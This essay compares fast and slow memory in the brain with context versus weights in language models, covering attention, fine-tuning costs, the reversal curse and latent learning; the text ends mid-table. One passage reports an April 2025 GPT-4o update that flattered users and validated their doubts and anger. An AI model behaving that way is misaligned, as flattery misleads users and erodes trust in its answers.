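# Fast and slow memory systems and the difference between in-context and in-weights behavior in language models

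## What a language model holds in its context and in its weights

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. People use these models as chat assistants and as the core of agents, which are applications that call a model repeatedly and carry out the actions specified in its output. What a model produces depends on its weights, which are the numbers inside the network that training sets, and on its context, which is the text available to it in the current session. A company that wants its assistant to behave differently can change either one. In neuroscience, complementary learning systems theory describes a division that looks similar. It holds that the brain learns with a fast store for single experiences and a slow store for general knowledge, and that material passes over time from the fast store to the slow one. Whether the theory is useful for understanding language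 models depends on how context and weights work.

### Tokens, weights and training

A model processes text in tokens, which *Context Compaction Theory* (Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) describes as words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. An average web page is about 2,500 tokens, according to Anthropic's *Pricing*. The model takes a sequence of tokens, computes a probability for every token that could come next, picks one, adds it to the sequence and starts again. The computation is mostly multiplication and addition, and the weights are the numbers the model multiplies by. Large models have billions of weights.

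Pretraining gives the weights most of their content. The network starts with random weights and predicts the next token throughout a very large body of text. After each batch, the training procedure shifts every weight a little in the direction that would have made the correct tokens more probable. One recent model with 8 billion weights trained on 15 trillion tokens. A single document barely changes the weights, but grammar, common facts and habits of reasoning end up in them because they improve predictions again and again.

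Fine-tuning continues training on a smaller, chosen set of material. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes two stages of this training for ChatGPT models. The model first trains on good responses written by people or existing models. In the second stage, reinforcement learning, the model writes responses, and training scores them using a set of reward signals and updates the model to make higher-rated responses more likely. Once the model is in service, its weights don't change unless the developer trains it again, even if a thousand customers correct the same mistake.

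### The context and attention

According to Anthropic's *Context windows*, a model's context includes the system prompt (standing instructions that the operator places at the start of every session), all messages so far, documents, tool results and the model's own output, including its reasoning. The context window is the maximum size of the context, which is 1 million tokens for Anthropic's newer models and 200,000 for the others.

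The network uses this text through attention. For each token, it computes something like a search request and compares it with a description it has computed for every earlier token. Good matches score high, and the network mixes in information from the earlier tokens in proportion to their scores. If a customer asks about a refund, the question's tokens can score high against a sentence about refunds in the system prompt, even with 20,000 tokens in between. The network repeats this over many layers, so its internal record of each token comes to include some information from the text before it.

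These intermediate results sit in a temporary store called the key-value cache. In *When Thoughts Become Memory*, Chlon and Huang (2026) point out that hiding a passage from attention after the model has processed it does not remove its influence, because the layers have already carried its information into every later cache entry. Removing that influence requires deleting the passage and recomputing everything after it. The weights stay the same throughout.

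### A refund rule in the prompt and in the weights

Suppose a retailer's assistant has always told customers that they have 30 days to ask for a refund, and the company cuts the period to 14 days. The easy fix is to add a line to the system prompt saying that refunds are available within 14 days of delivery. In the next session, the assistant gives the new answer. This is in-context learning, in which material in the context changes the model's behavior while the weights stay the same. *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (Chan, Santoro and colleagues, 2022) uses the term more narrowly, for generalizing from a few examples of a new concept, but instructions and documents also change behavior through the context.

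The company can also train the rule into the model. It collects many conversations in which the assistant applies the 14-day limit and fine-tunes the model on them until it gives the right answer without the rule in the prompt. (One way to get the conversations is context distillation, which trains a model to answer without a text in its context the way it answers with it.) This is in-weights learning, a change in behavior caused by training that alters the weights. If it works, the assistant has a disposition to say 14 days. A disposition is a tendency to answer or act in a certain way that is stored in the weights and appears without an instruction in the prompt.

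Nobody can tell from a single correct answer whether it came from the model's context or its weights. Chan and colleagues separated the two with a pair of tests on small models trained to label handwritten characters. To test in-context learning, they used characters that never occurred in training and gave them random labels for each sequence, so the answer could come only from the context. To test in-weights learning, they asked about a familiar character that did not appear in the context, so the answer could come only from the weights. The retailer can run the same check by asking the untrained model with the line in its prompt, then asking the trained model without it.

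### Practical differences

A model's prompt is much faster to change than its weights. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that turned out to flatter users and validate their doubts and anger. Late on a Sunday night, the company edited the system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous weights, which took around 24 hours. Training new weights would have taken longer, because it would have required data, a training run and another round of tests.

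One sentence in a prompt can be enough to change a model's behavior, whereas training usually needs many examples. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing and Internalizing Complex Policy Documents for LLM Agents*, trained artificial company policies into models with 32 billion weights, using between 1,000 and 30,000 worked examples. On their hardest policies, which contain nested conditions, the model Qwen-3-32B completed 53% of tasks with the document in its prompt. Without the document, it completed 1% after training on 1,000 examples and 36% after training on 30,000. An extra stage of training on generated material about the policy raised the 36% to 47%. A single refund period is far simpler than these policies and should need fewer examples, but the retailer would still have to write hundreds of them.

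The retailer also pays for a prompt on every call, but for training only once. *Multimodal Policy Internalization for Conversational Agents* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the policy prompts of commercial assistants run from about 1,000 to 50,000 tokens and a typical question from 50 to 200, so the policy is 20 to 250 times as long as the question. At the prices in OpenAI's *Flagship models*, a 50,000-token policy costs 40 cents per call on GPT-6.2 Astra, or 2 cents with prompt caching, in which the provider reuses its earlier processing of an unchanged opening. Training on the older GPT-4.1 costs $25 per million tokens. One pass through 30,000 examples of 1,000 tokens each would therefore cost $750, about as much as 37,500 calls with the cached policy. This comparison is rough, since it mixes two models and leaves out the labor of producing the examples, but it suggests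 why a company with heavy traffic and a long, stable rulebook might prefer training, which shortened prompts by up to 97.3% in the 2025 paper. Training the model on a one-line refund rule would save almost nothing. The retailer may also lack access to training, since OpenAI told developers on May 7, 2026 that organizations new to its self-serve fine-tuning could no longer start training jobs.

Capacity is harder to compare, because the two hold information in different forms. The context holds the exact text. A window of 1 million tokens holds about 400 average web pages, or about 4 megabytes, although Anthropic warns that accuracy and recall get worse as the window fills. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) measured the capacity of the weights by training small models on random sequences of tokens. These sequences have no patterns to learn,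 so a model can predict them better than chance only by memorizing them. The amount memorized stopped growing at about 3.6 bits per weight. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) says such estimates range from 2 to 4 bits.

The 3.6-bit estimate comes from models with fewer than 7 million weights each. If it also holds for the model with 8 billion, which is more than a thousand times larger, that model can store about 3.6 gigabytes, roughly 900 times the text in a full window. But it trained on 15 trillion tokens, which leaves about one bit for every 500 tokens, so it cannot store most of its training text word for word. Morris and colleagues found that models trained on ordinary text memorize until they reach capacity, then retain less about particular samples as they learn reusable patterns. A refund rule that appears once in that much text is unlikely to be stored as a separate item,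 while the same rule in the prompt is available word for word.

The effect of the prompt also ends with the session, because nothing from the chat remains in the model after the customer closes it. The 14-day line seems permanent only because the retailer's software sends it again at the start of each session. If the assistant promised one customer an exception, it is lost unless somebody recorded it. Such records can be kept in external memory, which is stored outside the model and from which software fetches items into the context. The example directory in Anthropic's *Memory tool* contains a file of refund policies. Chat applications that seem to remember earlier conversations can work the same way. Anthropic's application searches past chats and brings what it finds into the current one. Long sessions can also undergo compaction, which Anthropic's *Compaction overview* describes as replacing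 older turns with a summary that the model writes. An instruction missing from the summary no longer reaches the model.

A trained-in rule persists across sessions, but only in one version of one model. OpenAI keeps fine-tuned models available only until it retires their base models, and it has already marked GPT-4.1 as deprecated. The retailer can paste its line into the successor's prompt in a minute, but it would have to repeat the training. A trained-in rule can also make later changes harder. When Liu and colleagues put a new rule in the context to override part of a trained-in policy, Qwen-3-32B succeeded in at most 25% of tasks, compared with 53% when it worked from the prompt alone. A retailer that trained in a 14-day rule and later wants 21 days may find that adding one line to the prompt is no longer enough.

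Finally, the line in the prompt affects only the sessions that contain it, so the same weights can serve this retailer and a competitor with a 60-day policy at the same time. But a change to the weights affects everyone who uses that copy of the model, whatever they ask about. OpenAI's flattering update, for example, reached users of GPT-4o in ChatGPT generally. The company's early assessment was that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, may have caused the problem in combination.

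### How the weights determine the use of a context

How a model uses its context depends on its weights, which carry out every operation on the context, including the scoring that decides which earlier tokens count. The same text can therefore have very different effects in different models. Liu and colleagues tested their hardest policies on two models of the same size from the same family. With the policy document in the prompt, Qwen-3-32B completed 53% of tasks and the older Qwen2.5-32B completed 1%. After training on the policy, the older model reached 85%, so it was capable of the behavior but could not reach that level from the document in its prompt.

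Chlon and Huang give a more exact account. They measure what a body of data is worth to a model by the bits it saves when the model predicts new outcomes, and they prove that the expected saving has three parts:

saving = information stored about the question + prior repair − decoding loss

Prior repair corrects the model's general expectations, such as what format an answer should take, and even a context with no information about the question can provide it. Decoding loss is how far the model's prediction falls short of the best one possible from the stored information. A transformer (the usual design of language models, built on attention) stores all of the text that fits in its window. If the assistant still says 30 days when the 14-day line is in its prompt, the failure is in decoding, which depends on the weights. For GPT-2, a small model from 2019, Chlon and Huang put the decoding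 loss at at least 0.35 to 0.55 bits per token.

The ability to learn from context also comes from training. Chan and colleagues trained transformers with the same architecture on sequences of eight labeled characters followed by one to identify, and varied the statistics of the sequences. The models learned to use the labels in the context for new characters only if the same character often recurred within a sequence and the training data included many different characters that were each rare overall. A line in a system prompt affects a model's behavior because earlier training produced weights that make use of such lines.

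### The question and three views of it

The retailer's two options raise the problems that complementary learning systems theory addresses in the brain. The theory may also explain how context and weights compete to influence a model's behavior, how an effect of one becomes an effect of the other, and which determines the answer when the prompt gives 14 days and the weights give 30. Whether it does depends on what the context corresponds to, and there are three views. In the first, the context is a fast store that takes in single experiences immediately, and the weights are a slow store that extracts what many experiences share. In the second, the context is working memory, which holds material only for the current task, so the counterpart of the brain's fast store must be something else, such as external memory. In the third, context and weights are one system, and a context affects the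 output as a temporary change to the weights would. Chlon and Huang, for example, show that a transformer's cache can be rewritten exactly as a change to the weights whose size depends on the question.

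## The theory of fast and slow memory in the brain

Complementary learning systems theory began with the puzzle of why some people with brain damage lose their memories of recent months or years but keep much older ones. McClelland, McNaughton and O'Reilly (1995), in *Why There Are Complementary Learning Systems in the Hippocampus and Neocortex*, asked why the brain would record an experience in one place and then take weeks or years to build a second record in another. They found an answer in artificial neural networks, which can lose much of what they have learned when they are trained quickly on something new.

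### Amnesia after damage to the hippocampus

In the theory, the fast store is mainly the hippocampus, a small structure deep in each half of the brain. The slow store is the neocortex, the folded outer layer, which also carries out perception, language and reasoning. In 1957, Scoville and Milner described a patient, HM, whose operation had removed large parts of the hippocampus and nearby tissue on both sides of the brain. HM could hardly form new memories of events, and he had lost his memories of the weeks and months before the operation. His intelligence and older memories seemed intact.

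Hippocampal damage does not stop all learning. Patients can improve over several sessions at tracing a figure they see in a mirror. In the studies that McClelland and colleagues reviewed, patients were also as good as healthy people at judging whether a new item belonged with a set they had studied. But they did very badly at memorizing arbitrary pairs of words. They seemed unable to connect unrelated things after a few exposures, though they could still learn what many experiences had in common.

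The loss of earlier memories is worst for the most recent period, though in severe cases it goes back 15 years or more. Kim and Fanselow (1992) produced a similar pattern in rats. They put each rat in an unfamiliar box, paired a tone with a shock 15 times, and damaged the hippocampus 1, 7, 14 or 28 days later. Rats that had the operation after one day showed hardly any fear when they were put back in the box, while those that had it after 28 days showed much more.

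This means that something outside the hippocampus must have grown stronger in the weeks after training. If the brain simply made two records at once and the one in the hippocampus faded faster, hippocampal damage would never leave animals with a better memory of an older event than of a newer one. The strengthening process is called consolidation, and through it a memory that at first depends on the fast store can later be produced by the slow store alone.

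### Interference in a network with two weights

An experiment by McCloskey and Cohen (1989) suggests why the neocortex doesn't learn new material immediately. They gave a small neural network a standard memory task, in which people learn a list of word pairs, such as locomotive–dishtowel, and then a second list with the same first words and new partners, such as locomotive–banana. People who have mastered the second list can still recall more than half of the first. The network lost almost all of the first list before it got anything on the second list right. This is an extreme case of interference, where learning something new damages old knowledge stored in the same weights.

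A network with two weights is enough to show how this happens. It multiplies each of its two inputs by a weight and adds the results. Input (1,1) should give 1, and input (1,0) should give 0. Both weights start at 0. Each training step makes the smallest change to the weights that removes the whole error on the current input. It therefore splits a correction for (1,1) equally between the two weights, and applies a correction for (1,0) to the first weight only.

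| Step | Training input and target | Weights after the step | Output for (1,1) | Output for (1,0) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | (1,1) → 1 | (0.5, 0.5) | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | (1,0) → 0 | (0, 0.5) | 0.5 | 0 |
| 3 | (1,1) → 1 | (0.25, 0.75) | 1 | 0.25 |
| 4 | (1,0) → 0 | (0, 0.75) | 0.75 | 0 |
| 20 | (1,0) → 0 | (0, 0.999) | 0.999 | 0 |

At step 2, the answer for (1,1) falls from 1 to 0.5, although the weights (0, 1) would satisfy both facts. This happens because both facts use the first weight and step 2 accounts for only one of them. Alternating between the two facts halves the remaining error in every round and converges on (0, 1).

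Separate weights would prevent the damage. If the two inputs were (1,0) and (0,1), training on one would leave the answer for the other unchanged. Several researchers had reduced interference by making the network's internal patterns for different items overlap less. But as French noted in 1991, reducing the overlap gives up much of the benefit of sharing weights. What a network learns about robins can carry over to sparrows only if both use some of the same weights.

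Slow learning also has a statistical reason, which is that any one experience is partly due to chance. If each experience resets the weights completely, they reflect only the latest one. With steps a hundredth of that size, the weights are roughly an average over the last hundred experiences, which is a much better estimate of what is generally true.

### The penguin simulation

McClelland and colleagues tested these ideas on a network that Rumelhart had designed to learn facts about living things. Given a thing and a relation, such as "robin" and "can", the network should output every correct completion, in this case "grow", "move" and "fly". Over 500 passes through the facts, it learned to separate plants from animals first, and trees from flowers and birds from fish later. When they then taught it only that a sparrow is a bird, mixed in with the old facts, it also gave sensible answers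 about what a sparrow can do. It had learned to represent sparrows much as it represented robins and canaries.

Then they added the penguin, a bird that swims and cannot fly. In one version, they repeatedly presented only the penguin facts. The network learned them quickly, but it began to treat all animals, and to a lesser extent plants, as things that swim and don't fly. Its answers about fish improved slightly, since fish swim, but its answers about other birds got much worse. In the other version, they mixed the penguin facts with all the old ones. The network needed many more presentations of the penguin, but it learned the facts with hardly any damage to what it already knew.

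This is why the theory has two stores. The fast store can hold information about the penguin after a single encounter, so the learner can use it at once, and the slow store can take it in gradually, mixed with other examples. There is a little direct evidence that unmixed practice harms living brains. The neuroscientist Michael Merzenich told the three authors that highly repetitive movement tasks made the responses of cells in sensory cortex less distinct and led to a movement disorder, which mixed exercises could correct. This evidence concerns skilled movement, though, and may not apply to memory for facts.

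### Storage, recall and replay

A fast store also has to keep many similar experiences from interfering with each other. *What Learning Systems do Intelligent Agents Need?* (Kumaran, Hassabis and McClelland, 2016) explains how the hippocampus could do this, using the example of an animal that meets a lion at a watering hole. In rodents, about 200,000 input cells send signals to about a million cells in a part of the hippocampus called the dentate gyrus. Only 0.5 to 1% of the dentate gyrus cells are active at once, so two similar scenes activate mostly different cells, which is called pattern separation. In the next region, CA3, the connections between cells that are active together get stronger. When the animal later sees the watering hole, the part of the pattern that stands for the place reactivates the rest, including the part that stands for the lion. This process is called pattern completion.

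The hippocampus probably stores only part of the information in an experience. McClelland and colleagues assume that it stores a compressed sketch, and that the neocortex uses its existing knowledge to rebuild the rest. Memory is better for material with a familiar structure, as we would expect if they are right.

Replay is the repeated presentation of stored experiences, mixed with others, to the slow store. In the early 1990s, Wilson and McNaughton recorded 50 to 100 hippocampal cells at a time in rats. Cells that fired together while a rat explored a place tended to fire together again during sleep afterward, but not during sleep beforehand. According to Kumaran and colleagues, replay runs about 20 times faster than the original experience, so one event can recur many times in a single sleep. Disrupting the bursts of activity in which replay occurs impairs memory consolidation in rats,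 which is good evidence that replay helps cause consolidation. It is still unclear where the old material in the mixture comes from. The hippocampus may replay other recent memories, or the neocortex may generate examples from what it already knows.

McClelland and colleagues summarized the process in a small model. A memory has a strength between 0 and 1 in each store. Its strength in the fast store decays at a constant rate, and its strength in the slow store changes every day as follows:

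daily change in slow strength = C × fast strength × (1 − slow strength) − D × slow strength

C combines the frequency of replay with the size of the change at each replay, and D is the slow store's rate of forgetting. For Kim and Fanselow's rats, the fitted values were 0.04 for C and 0.011 for D, and the fast strength started at 0.8 and fell by about 5% a day. With these values, the slow strength rises from 0.03 right after training to about 0.20 after one week and 0.34 after four, when the fast strength has fallen to about 0.20. So a detail that occurred only once may fade from the fast store before replay has strengthened it much in the slow store, while anything that many experiences share is strengthened by each of them.

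Experiments on vocabulary suggest something similar in people. *An integrated framework for the learning, recognition and interpretation of words* (Gaskell, 2024) describes experiments in which adults learned invented words such as "cathedruke". They could recognize the new words almost perfectly soon afterward. Known words normally slow the recognition of similar ones, but "cathedruke" did not slow the recognition of "cathedral" at first. It did a week later. In a follow-up, the effect appeared within 12 hours if people had a night's sleep in that time, but not if they stayed awake. People can therefore recognize a new item before it affects how they use older knowledge. The role of sleep is harder to interpret. Kumaran and colleagues point out that replay during one night might only strengthen the record in the hippocampus, with the transfer to the neocortex taking much longer.

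### Fast learning of material that fits

In rats, the neocortex can apparently take in new material within two days, although the first version of the theory had led people to expect a long, gradual process. Tse and colleagues (2007) spent weeks training rats to find food at six places in an arena, each signaled by a different flavor. The rats then learned two new flavors and places in a single session, and they still remembered them after surgeons removed the hippocampus two days later. Rats that had to learn new pairs in an unfamiliar arena did not learn them as quickly.

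McClelland (2013), in *Incorporating Rapid Neocortical Learning of New Schema-Consistent Information Into Complementary Learning Systems*, added animals to the penguin network that fit what the network had already learned, such as a trout, which swims like other fish, and a cardinal, which flies like other birds. The network learned either one quickly and with little interference, even without mixing. At the same learning rate, learning the penguin was still slow and still damaged earlier learning. In the two-weight network, an extreme case would be a second fact that (1,0) gives 0.5. The weights after step 1 are (0.5, 0.5), so the network would already output 0.5 and the weights would not need to change.

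Kumaran and colleagues therefore amended the theory to say that slow learning is necessary only for material that conflicts with existing knowledge, and that the neocortex's learning speed depends on what it has already learned. This makes the theory harder to refute, since fast learning can now count as evidence that the material fit existing knowledge. But the simulation offers an independent check, because it predicts that fast learning and low interference should occur together. The revised theory also still needs the fast store. Rats without a hippocampus could not learn further pairs even in the familiar arena, and two days leave plenty of time for the hippocampus to replay new pairs to the neocortex.

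### Two systems within the hippocampus

The original theory left generalization mostly to the neocortex. But people who learn that A goes with B and B with C can soon infer that A and C are connected, and the hippocampus takes part in this inference. Kumaran and colleagues argue that it could do so while storing the two pairs as separate memories. Seeing A and C activates both memories, and because both contain B, A and C can be linked at the moment of recall.

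Singh and Schapiro (2026), in *Evidence for complementary learning systems within the hippocampus*, defend a different explanation, based on a network model that Schapiro helped develop. In this model, the route through the dentate gyrus and CA3 stores single episodes in separate patterns. A more direct route to region CA1 learns more gradually and uses overlapping patterns, so it can extract regularities within minutes or hours. The hippocampus would then contain a smaller version of the same division between fast and slow learning.

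The best evidence for this comes from patients. Healthy people who watch a stream of shapes in which certain pairs always occur together soon become sensitive to the pairs. In two studies, patients with amnesia performed at or near chance on such tasks. A patient whose damage was specific to the dentate gyrus succeeded, which suggests that the learning depends on some other part of the hippocampus. This evidence is thin, because there was only one such patient, and the amnesia studies tested people after the learning phase, so the patients may have learned the pairs and then forgotten them.

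Still, these results weaken the simple contrast drawn in 1995, in which amnesia spared the learning of shared structure. Learning speed and the overlap between patterns seem to vary by degree, and a brain may combine them in more than two ways. The interference argument holds even so, because it depends on those two properties and not on where in the brain they occur.

### When more replay makes the slow store worse

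Sun, Advani and colleagues (2023) showed in *Organizing memories for generalization in complementary learning systems* that more consolidation can do harm. Their model has three networks. The teacher, which stands for the environment, uses fixed weights to turn 100 input numbers into one output and adds random noise to the result. The student, which stands for the neocortex, has the same structure, but its weights can change. The notebook, which stands for the hippocampus, stores each example from the teacher immediately and can replay it later to train the student.

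In the main simulations, the notebook stored 100 examples and replayed them repeatedly. Sun and colleagues tracked the student's error on those stored examples, which measures memory, and its expected error on new ones, which measures generalization. When the teacher had no noise, both errors kept falling. When the signal was four times as strong as the noise, the memory error kept falling, but the generalization error fell at first and then rose. When the noise was 20 times as strong as the signal, any replay made generalization worse.

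The notebook replays every example with the noise it had when it was stored. Take the two-weight network again, and suppose that the true rule has weights (0, 1), but the recorded output for the input (1, 0) was 0.2 instead of 0. If replay continues until the student reproduces both records exactly, its weights will be (0.2, 0.8). It will then output 0.8 for the new input (0, 1), where the true rule gives 1. Further replay cannot correct this error, because the record stays the same. Fresh examples could correct it, since their noise would differ and tend to average out.

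The harm comes late because the student learns much of the regular pattern early. After that, removing the small remaining errors can require large changes in the weights, and much of what those changes fit is noise. In the model, the harm was worst when the number of stored examples equaled the number of weights the student could adjust.

Sun and colleagues propose that the brain moves a memory into the neocortex only as far as this improves generalization. Their example is a girl who spends a day at a lake with her father. It will help her later to know that birds can catch fish and that fresh strawberries taste sweet, so the neocortex should absorb these facts. Her father's shirt was the color of the strawberries, but knowing this won't help her later, so it can stay in the hippocampus as part of her memory of the day. Arbitrary facts can still transfer if they are reliable. For example,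 the link between the word "Paris" and the capital of France is arbitrary, but the neocortex can absorb it because it stays the same.

A programmer can decide when to stop training by holding out some examples and watching for the error on them to rise. The brain probably doesn't do this, and nobody knows what it does instead. It may rely on something cruder, such as how often or how intensely a thing occurred. Kumaran and colleagues suggest that the hippocampus replays rare but important experiences more often, so that a child's one encounter with an aggressive dog isn't lost among many friendly ones. This might keep the child safe, but it could also teach the child something false about dogs. The two proposals differ on which memories should get priority, and the teacher-student model doesn't settle the question because it measures only the accuracy of predictions, not the harm a bite does.

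### Whether detailed memories ever leave the hippocampus

On the standard view of consolidation, a memory eventually stops depending on the hippocampus. But according to multiple trace theory, trace transformation theory and contextual binding theory, the neocortex may come to hold the general content of an experience, while detailed memories of particular events depend on the hippocampus for as long as they last. If so, damage to the hippocampus should remove detailed memories of every age about equally, instead of mainly recent ones.

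Sun and colleagues write that a growing number of experiments have found memories that remain dependent on the hippocampus. Kumaran and colleagues, one of whom helped create the original theory, also acknowledge some evidence for this. So the claim that the fast store holds memories only until they transfer seems too strong. The 1995 paper allowed that many details would fade before they could transfer, but it didn't explain why a detail that survived for decades should still need the hippocampus.

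In the teacher-student model, unpredictable details should stay in the fast store because moving them would damage the slow store's predictions. Depending on how predictable the experience was, damage to the fast store can cause amnesia that is worst for recent memories, amnesia that is equally bad for memories of all ages, or no amnesia. This flexibility is also a weakness, because there is not yet a way to measure how predictable the material in past experiments was. A proper test would have to vary predictability while keeping the amount of detail the same. The case for two stores doesn't depend on the result, because interference would be a problem whether all memories transfer or only some.

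### Five testable claims

The theory and its revisions can be stated as five claims that don't mention brain regions. The claims can therefore be tested on any system that might have a fast store and a slow one, including a language model with its context and weights.

1. Division of labor: One store takes in a single experience at once and keeps it apart from others, while the other changes a little with each of many experiences and extracts what they share. Evidence that a single store does both jobs equally well would count against this.
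2. Interference: Training the slow store quickly on material that conflicts with its knowledge damages that knowledge. The damage is much smaller if the material fits, or if training mixes it with old examples. The claim fails if unmixed training on conflicting material leaves the rest intact.
3. Replay: Material passes from the fast store to the slow one through repeated presentation among other examples. Blocking the presentation should block the transfer, and leaving out the other examples should cause interference.
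4. Selective transfer: The slow store generalizes best if it absorbs only the predictable part of what the fast store holds. If experience is noisy and limited, copying all of it should improve recall of old cases and worsen performance on new ones.
5. Separable damage: Losing the fast store removes recent and specific memories but spares older general knowledge, while damage to the slow store impairs that general knowledge. The claim fails if the two always disappear together.

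## The view that the context is a fast store and the weights a slow one

James McClelland helped create complementary learning systems theory. In the abstract of his 2026 talk at the machine learning conference ICLR, *Complementary Learning Systems in Brains and Machines*, he writes that AI systems have complementary learning systems too, "in a sense". He connects them to the brain through the modern Hopfield network, a mathematical model of memory. On this view, the context does the job of the hippocampus and the weights do the job of the neocortex. The case for this view rests partly on how attention works and partly on what models can do with a fact in their context but not with the same fact in their weights.

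### Attention as recall from a cue

For each token, a model computes three lists of numbers. The key is what later tokens can find it by, the value is the content it passes on, and the query is a description of the information that would be useful at this point. Gershman, Fiete and Irie (2025), in *Key-value memory in the brain*, compare keys to the index of a book, which helps a reader find a page but doesn't contain what is on it. Attention combines the three lists in one formula:

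output = softmax(qKᵀ)V

Here q is the current token's query, K is a table with the keys of all tokens so far, and V is a table with their values. The calculation goes as follows:

1. Multiply the query by each key, number by number, and add up the products. This is qKᵀ, and it gives every token a score that is higher the better its key matches.
2. Turn the scores into shares with the softmax function, which raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides by the total.
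3. Multiply each value by its share and add up the results.

(Models also divide the scores by the square root of the key's length, so that long keys don't produce extreme scores.)

Suppose the retailer's prompt has a line about refunds, a line about delivery and a greeting, and treat each line as a single item. A customer's question about refunds matches them with scores of 4, 1 and 0. The shares are then 93.6%, 4.7% and 1.7%, so the output is almost entirely the content of the refund line. But if the prompt still contains the old 30-day line, and that line scores 3.5, the new line gets 60% and the old one 36%, so the output blends the two.

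Memory researchers know this form of recall well. John Hopfield's 1982 network stores patterns and, given part of one, settles on the most similar stored pattern. This is pattern completion, the process by which the sight of the watering hole brings back the lion. The original network could hold only about 14 random patterns of 100 numbers each, even allowing for small errors. *Hopfield Networks is All You Need* (Ramsauer, Schäfl and colleagues, 2020) studied a modern version whose capacity grows exponentially with the length of the patterns. This version usually retrieves a pattern in a single step, and the paper showed that this step is the same calculation as attention. The retrieval error shrinks exponentially as a pattern becomes more distinct from the others, but when several patterns are alike, the network returns an average of them. The context therefore needs pattern separation for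 the same reason the hippocampus does.

Bhandarkar and McClelland (2025), in *Neural Computation Without Slots*, explain how the fast and slow parts work together. The matrices that turn a token into its query, key and value are weights, and they change gradually over many training sequences. The model computes the keys and values as soon as it reads a text. The brain probably has nothing like a cache, so Bhandarkar and McClelland built small transformers that store keys and values in fast-changing connections instead. They tested these models on a task that required matching letters and tracking upper and lower case. An ordinary transformer got everything right, while the new versions reached about 90%, because a new item sometimes overwrote an old one. Fixed connections that steered each item to its own cell brought the best versions to 100%. The dentate gyrus may do something similar for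 CA3, so the brain could perform a version of attention using parts already in the theory.

However, the formula fits too many systems to show whether the context is a fast store in the theory's sense. Gershman and colleagues describe a proof that a simple network layer trained in the usual way is also equivalent to a key-value memory, with its past inputs as the keys and its past errors as the values. By that standard, the weights also recall things from cues. *Content-addressable memories as a computing primitive for today's AI and beyond* (2026) suggests that circuits linking the cortex and the thalamus, which keep short-term memories active, may also retrieve information much as attention does. To answer the question, we need to compare what models can do with information in the context and information in the weights.

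### The reversal curse

A model that has learned a fact in one direction often can't use it in the other. Berglund and colleagues named this the reversal curse in 2023. According to the National Academies' *Exploring the Bidirectional Relationship Between Artificial Intelligence and Neuroscience* (2024), McClelland gave a workshop the example of GPT-4, which named Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother but failed to identify Pfeiffer's son. This fits how training works, since a sentence that begins with Cruise and ends with Pfeiffer trains the model to produce her name after his but does little to make his name more likely after hers.

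The reversal curse disappears when the fact is in the context. McClelland called this "an exciting clue" in *Capturing Intelligence in Brains and Machines*, the slides for the same talk. He argued that people don't seem to learn new information directly in the neocortex and rely instead on a special fast system in the medial temporal lobe, which contains the hippocampus. If a model's context plays the same role, a person who has just heard one sentence about Pfeiffer is like a model with that sentence in its prompt.

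In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry, McClelland and colleagues (2025) compared learning in context with learning in weights, using the same 3,600 sentences about invented celebrities. One sentence, for example, identified Daphne Barrington as the director of a certain film. They either fine-tuned Gemini 1.5 Flash, an older Google model, on all the sentences or put all of them in its context. Then they gave the model descriptions that had appeared only after the name, and compared the probabilities it assigned to the right name and three wrong ones. With the sentences in context, the model was nearly perfect. After fine-tuning, it was right almost 0% of the time, although guessing would give 25%. This was because some other celebrities' names had followed their descriptions in training, and the fine-tuned model always assigned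 higher probabilities to those names, whatever the description.

The advantage of context was smaller in another test, for which the researchers wrote 2,200 short documents about 110 categories of animals and objects, replacing the nouns, verbs and adjectives with invented words. A model might read that "gruds" are a type of "abmes", and then have to work out that abmes include gruds. Fine-tuning alone did better than chance on these reversals, probably because related facts in the documents pointed to the same answer. Context still did better overall, but it hardly helped with categories that had only one fact in the documents.

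One of their smaller experiments fits the theory particularly well. The model had to learn an invented procedure for transforming mathematical expressions from a few worked examples. With few examples, it generally did better when they were in its context than when it was fine-tuned on them. As the number of examples grew, in-context performance stayed about the same, while fine-tuned performance kept improving. We would expect this if the context can use a single experience immediately and the weights need many.

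Other results from the study are harder to reconcile with this view. A fast store should keep its items separate, but the researchers found interference as the context got longer, and for the largest datasets they included only an eighth of the documents. Models also performed much worse from context when the celebrities' names were replaced with nonsense. With a smaller model, Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B, putting the information in context worked less well than fine-tuning on some tests, including simple logical deductions. The context seems to be a good fast store only when the weights can process it well. The study also used just one family of models, although other researchers have found the reversal curse in several.

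The weights can store a reversed fact if the training data includes the reversal. Lampinen and colleagues had a model write out rephrasings, reversals and other inferences from the documents in its context, then added these to the training data. Fine-tuning then matched in-context learning on the celebrities and often did better on the invented categories, because the model had now been trained to use the facts in these ways.

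### Latent learning

The reversal curse may be one case of a broader failure of latent learning, which means picking up information that is useless for the present task and using it for a later one. In experiments that Blodgett began in 1929 and Tolman continued, rats that were neither hungry nor thirsty wandered through mazes and ignored the food and water in them. When the rats were later hungry or thirsty, they went straight to the food or water. Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues (2025) argue in *Latent learning* that models often can't use what is in their weights this way.

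Suppose a model is trained on documents that state that Plato taught Aristotle and then include the question "Whom did Plato teach?" The model will learn to answer that question with or without the document in its context. If it has also learned from other documents how to reverse a fact, it can answer "Who taught Aristotle?" when the document is in its context. Without the document, it will generally fail, even though it has learned both the fact and how to reverse it.

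To test this, the researchers trained small transformers from scratch on several tasks:

- **Reversals:** The data contained 20,000 facts about 1,000 invented entities, and the reverse of all but 200 of them. The test asked for the missing 200.
- **Codebooks:** Each of 4,096 codes gave a substitute for each of 40 symbols. The model saw all the codes in full, but for some codes it never practiced encoding certain symbols. The test asked it to encode messages made up only of those symbols, without the code in its context.
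- **Mazes:** Each maze contained 20 objects, and the model practiced finding 15 of them. The test sent it to the other five, which it had often passed.

The experimenters compared ordinary models with models that had perfect retrieval, meaning that the context always contained at least one past document or maze run with the necessary information. In most tasks, they added randomly chosen documents or runs, for a total of three to seven. They provided retrieval during both training and testing.

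| Task | Ordinary model | With perfect retrieval | With retrieval, but no in-context practice in training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reversals | Near 0% | High | About 12% |
| Codebooks | Near 0% | High | About 6% |
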